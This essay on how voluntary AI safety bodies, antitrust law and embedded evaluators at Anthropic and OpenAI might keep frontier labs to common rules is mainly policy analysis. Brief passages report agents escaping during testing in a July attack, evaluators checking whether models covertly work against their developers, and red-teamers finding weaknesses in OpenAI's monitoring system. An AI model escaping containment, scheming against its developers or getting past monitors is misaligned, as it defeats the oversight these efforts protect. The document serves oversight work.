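The choice between a small, strict body and a broader, looser one depends even more on whether risks add up across labs or come mainly from the least careful one. Most failures in customer service software harm only the customers who use it, so better testing at three labs out of six does a lot of good. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon can harm everybody, including the careful labs' customers. If the worst lab largely determines the danger, two weeks of testing at all six may be safer than eight weeks at three. A small, strict body therefore suits ordinary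 product failures better than catastrophic misuse.

Members also have more reason to leave a body when its rules are strict and outsiders are free to take their customers, as in the earlier coalition example. A broad body brings those competitors in, but reluctant members can then press for weaker rules.

Governments avoided some of this trade-off with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it at first. They restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave outsiders a reason to join. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main chemicals instead of halving them as originally planned, and every country eventually joined. But only a few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available. AI labs have no obvious substitute for their most capable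 models, and a voluntary body can't restrict trade.

### Why do open committees take so long?

In a body that decides by consensus, a company can defect by continuing to object. It would get a usable rule sooner if it compromised, but holding out may get it a rule that suits its products better, and it can keep selling under the old rules in the meantime.

Timothy Simcoe studied this problem in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), using data from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can take part in the IETF, and its working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. Simcoe examined the years from 1993 to 2003, when the internet grew from a mainly academic network into a huge business and the IETF began to produce standards more slowly.

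A small example shows why money might have this effect. Two companies have rival designs, and each has an even chance of winning at the next meeting. The company whose design becomes the standard earns 10, the other earns 10 − g, and another meeting costs each company 1. If the losing company accepts defeat today, it gets 10 − g. If it holds out, it can expect 10 − g/2 − 1, so holding out is better whenever g is more than 2. If nobody makes much money from a standard, g is small and the loser gives in, but a large commercial advantage for the winning design gives both sides reason to keep arguing.

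Simcoe needed to separate commercial conflict from other causes of delay, such as harder technical problems. He used participants' email addresses to estimate how many came from companies, a measure he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then compared formal standards with IETF documents that offered advice or described experiments, which give companies less to fight over. Greater commercial involvement slowed the standards more than the other documents, and Simcoe linked the decade's slowdown to these conflicts. The comparison is persuasive for internet standards, but everyone has to be able to use the same technical standard, while labs could follow different safety rules for a while.

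Simcoe's explanation depends on conflict, so a small body could still be slow. Three fierce competitors could argue for a year about which lab's tests should become the standard, because the winner would already have the staff and software to run them. An inclusive body might move quickly on a question where nobody has much to lose, such as how to format an incident report.

The US standards process will offer a test. ANSI coordinates voluntary standards in the US, and in June 2026 its *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, government, academics and civil society to write a framework for managing frontier AI risks by consensus. The framework is meant to cover dangers such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats, where a strict rule could delay a very profitable model. Based on Simcoe's evidence, the participants are likely to take longest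 over those parts.

### Can members make rules for everyone else?

If governments or large customers require compliance with a safety standard, companies that had no part in writing it must follow it to stay in business. That makes a seat on the body that writes it more valuable, because a member can prepare for the standard before outside competitors have seen it. A member acting in bad faith could also push for a definition of dangerous models that covers a competitor's products but not its own.

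In a closed body, the members may all have the same interests. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading US labs of forming a cartel in the name of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails and that the argument is about who writes them and whose interests they protect. An inclusive body makes it harder for members to write rules that protect only themselves, because competitors would be there to object.

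Outsiders have a similar complaint about official talks. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met the US government at the White House to discuss how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Companies that have read a private rulebook can design their next models to comply, which gives them an advantage over companies that may have to guess what it requires.

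Companies can also influence outsiders without a shared body. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which careful developers attract better staff and competitors copy their practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, as Anthropic's chief executive, of his company's influence. The mechanism is plausible for practices that researchers like and companies can afford, but competitors have much less reason to copy a costly delay.

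### Would the public trust it?

A company may follow a safety rule partly to earn the trust of customers and legislators. It gains more if outsiders believe the body that vouches for it. Outsiders have good reason to be sceptical of a closed body, because the members judging a company may soon need leniency themselves.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company could benefit from a common pace that stops others from catching up, even if its concern about safety is sincere. Bill Gates has also argued that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, according to Stan.

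Including critics can make a safety body more credible, especially if they can dissent publicly. But that credibility also makes membership more valuable to a company that secretly breaks the rules, because its customers will trust it more until somebody discovers the breach. An inclusive body therefore needs better detection to justify the extra trust.

A very large membership creates a different problem, because members have less reason to watch each other. When a body has only three members and one has an accident, reporters will ask the other two what they knew, but few people will blame an insurer or a bank for belonging to the same 120-member alliance as the company that had the accident.

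### What do Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan?

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a closed body, at least at first. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July 2026 that the US create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the funding because skilled staff and large-scale tests would be expensive. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since modelled their plan on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers.

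Most of the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site that published The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A detailed summary of that report is available in Chinese from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working group had discussed four tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before their release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
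- deciding how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

The group had not agreed whether the authority should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that insiders also questioned its technical expertise.

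The three companies originally wanted a federal role. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. 李's account links this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, while Stan reports that the order lacked enough support inside the administration, and both could be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on industry standards before the government became more involved.

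Without federal backing, the authority would have much less power to make an unwilling developer take part, and a member would lose less by leaving. A government can make testing a condition of selling a model, but three competitors can only offer benefits to developers that join and create bad publicity for those that don't.

Meta and many developers of open models would not be part of the first round of assessments. The standards might apply to them later if their models crossed a capability threshold, which the authority itself would set. The founders had not settled who could become a member. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers. The founders could partly address that concern by admitting any developer whose models cross the threshold and giving it a vote on changes to the threshold.

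By early December, no first-hand source had confirmed that the authority had opened, and OpenAI still called its ideas for shared standards a proposal. The authority is therefore best treated as a plan.

### What did the White House Accord add?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is broader. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (listed as xAI in some reports) signed it along with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta signed even though Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta prefers each company to take responsibility for the safety of its own products.

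The Accord fits that preference fairly well, because each company sets up its own controls, picks its own auditor, and reports to its own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains the four measures. The dates below come from The Standard's report of a White House statement on 3 December.

| Measure | What each company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on its models | Monitor their capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
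| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditor, and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A signatory that complies keeps the goodwill of an administration that buys AI and can regulate it, and may also weaken the case for tougher laws. Breaking the Accord would probably save only the wages of a small team and an auditor's fee, which are minor for companies of this size. We should therefore expect good compliance with these deadlines but, following Downs and colleagues' argument, infer little from it.

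A signatory could save time and money by complying weakly. The Accord has no common auditor or testing method, so one company could hire a demanding evaluator and give it wide access, while another could choose a narrow check of its paperwork, and both would meet the deadline. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. They might reduce these differences, or they might settle on the least demanding version.

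The planned Standards Authority could fill this gap by certifying auditors. But if governments or customers required certified auditors, a body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would help decide who could audit Meta and SpaceX. Those two companies would have good reason to ask for seats or to support a competing list of auditors.

Some deadlines are also firmer than others. The companies agreed to hire auditors by a fixed date, but said only that they would "aim" to have their board committees meet. LaCasse, following the news site Semafor, calls the dates binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

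### What do broad principles ask of companies?

The Dumfries House Principles require even less. According to The National, King Charles presented them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, with executives from the companies that helped draft them.

Under the ten principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and humans should stay in control. Another principle gives developers and the organisations that use their models "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". These phrases don't specify how long a company should test a model or when it should hold one back. The principles have no announced inspections or penalties.

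A company that supports the principles gains some good publicity and a place in later conversations. If it then defected, others would struggle to prove it. A developer that released a dangerous model after a short test could say that it had considered the risk and judged the test proportionate. The principles might still help if courts or legislators later defined their terms more precisely, since companies would find it awkward to reject a duty they had already accepted.

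Several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, backed another broad declaration in Paris on 9 November, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). They supported independent tests and better incident reporting. The companies also promised to tell others about known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. The declaration remained open to new supporters but had no timetable or penalties.

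### Is breadth to blame for the weak rules?

At first sight, the 2026 cases support Downs and colleagues. Three companies planned common rules for incident reports and auditors, six companies signed an Accord that lets each choose its own auditor, and a wider group helped write principles with no enforcement. The companies' individual proposals go further. OpenAI suggested that no lab should pass certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, and Amodei called for legislation with embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI improves itself.

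But this comparison unfairly favors the closed body, because its rules are still only ideas. The Accord was probably more ambitious before six companies and a president had to accept the text, and the Standards Authority's plan may also become less ambitious when its founders write down the details. If the Authority launched with weak rules, the apparent link between small size and strictness would disappear.

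The Accord may also be weak for reasons other than its breadth, since President Trump might have refused a stricter text even if only the three willing companies had taken part. Zuckerberg's signature suggests that modest terms made it easier for Meta to join, but he could also have signed to avoid being the only chief executive absent from the White House. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations are correct.

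It is too soon to compare how well members behave. The Standards Authority has no rules for members to break, the Accord's first deadline is 31 December, and the Dumfries principles are new and vague. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also took part in all three efforts, so nobody can attribute their overall conduct to any one effort.

The Accord will provide a little evidence in early 2027, when outsiders can check whether all six signatories have named an auditor and whether their board committees have met. Later audits could provide more. If Meta's or SpaceX's auditor found a serious fault and the company delayed a profitable model to fix it, that would be evidence that a broad agreement can restrain even a reluctant member.

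## Does competition law let rivals hold one another to safety rules?

A company whose auditor finds a serious fault can delay its own model without worrying about competition law. Legal difficulty starts when several companies agree to delay together or to punish a competitor that refuses. These agreements are among the strongest tools a voluntary safety body has. In the earlier coalition example, the full group held together only if members that left would lose a valuable benefit. But if competitors jointly withhold such a benefit, a court may treat that as a boycott, and it may treat an agreement on when to release models as a cartel limiting supply.

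### What US law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US law on agreements between competitors. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban most business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints.

Judges treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means they don't ask whether the agreement did any harm or had a good purpose. This rule usually covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. For other agreements, judges apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against benefits such as a better product. Felstead notes that most US antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason. Both rules apply only to agreements, so a lab that pauses because it fears an accident, or because it has seen a competitor pause, hasn't broken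 this part of the Act.

Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that a defendant can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI labs that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument, that competing on speed makes models dangerous.

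Labs might find a better precedent in a 1984 case about televised college football. The court did not treat the colleges' limits on broadcasts as automatically illegal, because sports teams have nothing to sell until they agree on some rules, but the colleges still lost. Felstead thinks labs that used an independent auditor and objective tests could try a similar argument. The analogy is strained, though, because a lab can sell a model without agreeing on anything with its competitors.

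The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Act, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win normally receive three times their losses. A lab could therefore be sued over a safety agreement even if federal officials chose not to challenge it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects some joint work. Judges must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and standards bodies, and ventures and bodies that notify the government in advance can limit any damages to the actual loss. Felstead reads the Act as covering joint safety tests and technical benchmarks if the labs have a contract. It probably doesn't cover an agreed pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. He suggests that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses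 that are temporary, open to review, and tied to a specific danger.

### Which kinds of cooperation are risky?

The table ranks the main forms of cooperation by their risk under US law. It broadly follows Felstead and the law firms that wrote about AI safety agreements in autumn 2026, except that the entry on expulsion draws on older court cases.

| What the labs do together | Legal risk | What makes it worse |
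|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks and vulnerabilities | Low | Including prices, release dates or product plans |
| Design common tests or test one another's models | Low to moderate | Circulating results for unreleased models |
| Set common standards for releasing a model | Moderate | Agreeing on dates, or choosing thresholds that mainly delay outsiders |
| Expel a member or refuse to deal with it | Varies | Withholding something a company needs in order to compete |
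| Agree to slow down or pause | High | Having no joint project that the delay serves |

Competition law restricts labs least when they share warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns, and a 2015 law exempted such exchanges outright. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, this approach is a useful model for reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't settle whether labs can coordinate on capabilities or release timing. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing information about threats is close to what the agencies described in 2014, so the Forum's members have little legal excuse for staying silent about a vulnerability.

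Shared tests carry more antitrust risk if they show competitors what a lab is about to release. Two recent appeals court decisions on hotel pricing software offer a rough guide. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information. By analogy, an evaluator that examined each lab separately would be legally safer than one that gave every lab the others' results. The hotel cases were about prices, though, and courts may be more lenient about test scores.

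A common release standard creates less legal risk if members are free to ignore it, but that freedom also makes it less useful as a safety rule. For example, a standard might call for certain safeguards once a model can break into networks by itself. Each lab still makes its own commercial decisions if it can choose how to respond, but if the labs promise one another to hold back any model that lacks those safeguards, they come closer to an agreement on output.

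An agreed slowdown is the hardest arrangement to defend under competition law. Holland & Knight expects a court to view labs that agree to slow down collectively very differently from labs that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. Felstead warns that a contract to pause after a failed test could be illegal per se, and sees some of the same danger in a scheme where every lab must stop because of one auditor's finding.

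A pause that the law requires would not violate the Sherman Act. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Companies could obey such an order together without an antitrust exemption.

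Informal encouragement from officials gives companies much less protection. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to raise its price, then argued in their defence that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that this gave them no immunity. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on industry standards, but under that ruling this wouldn't protect them if the standards unlawfully limited output.

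### When can a safety body expel a member?

In the leading case on expulsion, a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing in 1978. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same price as members, but it lost its share of the profits. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that such an expulsion isn't illegal per se unless the group has market power or controls something that companies need to compete.

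The benefits that keep members from leaving a safety body also make expelling them legally risky. A lab that lost only a newsletter and a few working groups would struggle to show harm to competition, but it wouldn't fear expulsion much. Losing pooled computing power, or a certificate that big customers demand, would hurt it far more and give it a stronger case in court.

A body could reduce the legal risk by withholding only benefits that members created together and that a company can replace elsewhere at some expense. It could also state in advance which breaches lead to expulsion and let the accused company reply. The 1985 decision didn't require a hearing, but a company that can't learn why its competitors expelled it can more easily argue that they wanted to remove a rival.

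Hearings also take time, and a slow response helps a company that cheats just as slow detection does. If a body spent months on hearings and appeals, it could lose much of the benefit of having an evaluator who found the breach in days. It could suspend some of the company's benefits during the case, but it might then be punishing an innocent company.

### The 2026 fight over an exemption

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he also asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The request seems to have grown by 7 October, when Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'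 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted barriers to protect them from challengers, which he called "moat digging". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports this as his personal opinion, so it is a warning about how an exemption would likely be received, not a ruling on any agreement.

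Two former Biden administration enforcers also saw no need for special treatment. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said that existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products and contained no AI exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety and security.

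Kanter's argument works well for shared warnings, but it doesn't address the risk that a lab will lose business if it tests and its rivals don't. Khan's answer to that problem is more direct, since she favors binding public rules. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that she supports a bill that would require AI companies to have a public charter to operate, much as banks do.

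The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who has been running its Antitrust Division, said on 17 September that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. He added that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement on cyberattacks to cover AI.

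Labs could also use the department's business review procedure. A company describes a plan in writing, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The procedure would suit a specific proposal, such as a common format for incident reports. But a favourable letter doesn't bind the courts or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind.

Official attitudes can change quickly. According to CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail*, people who know Woodward's work say he strongly opposes prosecuting corporations. That may reassure labs for now, but his successors could prosecute an agreement made today, since the usual time limit for criminal antitrust cases is five years. The two agencies issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in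 July that the agencies were working on a new version.

Among the antitrust experts whom the Chamber, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common view was that guidance would be better than an exemption. One feared that a law written by Congress would become obsolete as the technology changed. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that labs already have more room to cooperate than one might think from the dispute (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

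The narrowest proposal in Congress, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Because it covers only information sharing, it would make the Forum's work legally safer without legalising an agreement to slow development. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill.

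By early December there was no public sign that this proposal had become law, or that the agencies had issued new guidelines or a review letter on AI safety. The Justice Department did publish an AI memo on 3 December, but it covers how companies use AI and comply with existing law (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The memo also cites the White House Accord's call for rigorous internal controls, which might make prosecutors pay more attention to whether a company has them.

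### Can customers sue over a slowdown?

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the chatbots' makers in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

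The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement, because an executive who praises a competitor's essay hasn't obviously promised to do anything. They also need to show that they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers claimed that Google's search deals had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers would similarly have to show which better models they would have received, and when.

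Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, though. The complaint treats public statements as evidence of a conspiracy and cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked for government support to slow automated AI development. Lawyers may now advise executives to say less about what they would do if their competitors slowed down too, which would make it harder for labs to build the trust they need to cooperate in a repeated game.

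### Could a safety body become a cartel?

Suppose three large labs agree that any model above a certain capability needs six months of testing and a $20 million audit (the figures are invented). The large labs have already released models above that level and keep selling them, while a smaller competitor about to reach it must wait six months and pay for an audit it can barely afford. The large labs might be acting in good faith, believing that the threshold is right without noticing how much it benefits them.

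AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* objects that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can clear it. It adds that the large labs are linked through their investors, with Microsoft owning about 27% of OpenAI and Amazon and Alphabet holding stakes in Anthropic. The newsletter overstates how many obligations the labs currently share, but its point about thresholds is sound. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar worries about strengthening the largest firms.

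Cooperation can also make products less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main US car manufacturers and their trade association, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Such an agreement spares each manufacturer the cost of matching a cleaner competitor. AI labs could likewise agree that a two-week test is enough, so that none of them has to match a competitor that wants to test for eight.

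A legal exemption would make both dangers worse, because excluded companies and customers could no longer sue. Ferguson's suspicion therefore applies most strongly to companies that want to write the safety rules, make them compulsory for others, and have immunity for the meetings where they write them. Gomez of Cohere has likewise objected to rules written "behind an antitrust waiver".

### Does inclusion make cooperation safer in law?

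Defenders of safety bodies reply that a body can admit any company that meets published criteria, and let independent critics check how it applies them. US law gives this reply some support. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down rules that let members of the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, obstruct local competitors that wanted to join. More explicit support comes from the legal protection for standards bodies, which is available only to organisations whose procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part in the organisation.

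The Forum would find it harder to defend rejecting a competitor for lacking "clear intentions to contribute" than for failing a named test, even a very hard one. Published criteria can therefore be strict, provided they relate to safety and members apply them to themselves.

Open membership doesn't prevent abuse, however. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel manufacturers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company that led the campaign was not immune from antitrust law. An AI safety body with cheap membership and simple majority votes could have the same problem. Reserving seats for different interests, as the Forest Stewardship Council does with its three chambers,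 would make it much harder for one industry to win a vote by recruiting members.

Critics can help by checking whether a threshold has a technical basis. They would be less convincing to a court if the members chose, paid and could dismiss them. Even a unanimous vote of independent critics wouldn't make it lawful for competitors to fix prices or divide up customers.

Including more rivals may increase the legal risk of a slowdown. If three of six equally strong labs agree to wait, their customers can buy from the other three, but they have no alternative if all six agree. The agencies' old guidelines reflected similar logic, with "safety zones" for groups that held no more than 20% of a market, or for research ventures that faced at least three independent competitors. A body that included every frontier developer could not meet either condition. Yet it would also be the body most likely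 to stop outsiders from taking members' business, which was the main reason for including rivals.

Including rivals and critics protects a safety body fairly well against the charge that it shuts competitors out, but not against the charge that its members have agreed to compete less. This protection also has drawbacks, because seeking consensus can weaken the rules, and hearings and appeals delay punishment. A safety body could limit these problems by keeping its membership open but having a small independent panel judge individual breaches under published rules.

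### How does European law differ?

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but companies can defend an agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. Unlike under the US per se rule, this defence is available even for serious restrictions, though it seldom succeeds. If all the leading labs joined an agreement, they would find it hard to meet the last condition.

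European enforcers may also need less proof of an agreement. Mayer Brown reports a senior Commission official's view that concerted practices or an exchange of information can be enough in cases about pricing algorithms. Labs that shared release plans could therefore face enforcement even if they never promised to follow those plans.

EU competition rules make it easier for rivals to write standards together than to require one another to follow them. The European Commission's guidelines say that a standard will normally be acceptable if anyone can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, companies can use it on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. A compulsory standard may still be legal, but it loses this presumption. A separate regulation protects joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, unless they agree to limit output.

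In 2021 the Commission also fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies had met to discuss technical matters, and the Commission accepted that some of that cooperation was legitimate.

European labs have less need for a private pact on releases because signatories to the code of practice under the AI Act already commit to withholding models with unacceptable risks. Each company makes that commitment to regulators rather than to competitors, so it can comply whether or not the others do.

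## Which rules make membership binding?

A company that signs the European code answers to a regulator, but members of a voluntary body answer mostly to one another. The body's rules therefore bind them only if someone notices a breach soon and the member that broke the rules then loses more than it gained. Four arrangements might achieve this: evaluators who work inside the labs, a shared auditor whose findings bind every member, an insurer, and a self-regulator with government backing.

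### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators in the labs, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Coordination needs willing competitors and governments, but a company can let evaluators in on its own, and Anthropic promised to do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

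Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the July attack on Hugging Face supports it, because the agents in that attack escaped during testing.

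Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted text.

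Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what evaluators at both companies examine and the main limits on them.

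| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Redactions; no customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor its models | One training run at first; access on agreed terms |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Redactions; restricted contact with staff |
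| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR will study reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, at OpenAI. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks.

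In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the evaluators, supports his criticism. It describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and states that this is not comparable to an employee's access. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

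In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

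ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also described the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. The programme may well satisfy the Accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor, while falling short of Altman's pledge. Outsiders noticed this shortfall within a day or so because the evaluators had published their terms. So far, the only consequence for OpenAI has been some bad publicity.

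### Can a lab's guest be independent?

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The financial condition is easier to meet than the operational one. METR accepts no payment for this work, but labs give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace.

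Operational dependence is much harder to avoid, because the lab chooses the evaluator, controls what it sees and decides whether to invite it back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some assessment teams and select the staff they talk to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's terms confirm that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, and list security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as grounds for screening them.

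Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's research could still make OpenAI's models safer, but an evaluator that reports mainly to its host does little to expose a breach.

METR's record of unwelcome findings is the best reply to the sceptics. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that this part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.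 An evaluator can evidently criticise a company and be invited back, at least while the company wants to be seen as open.

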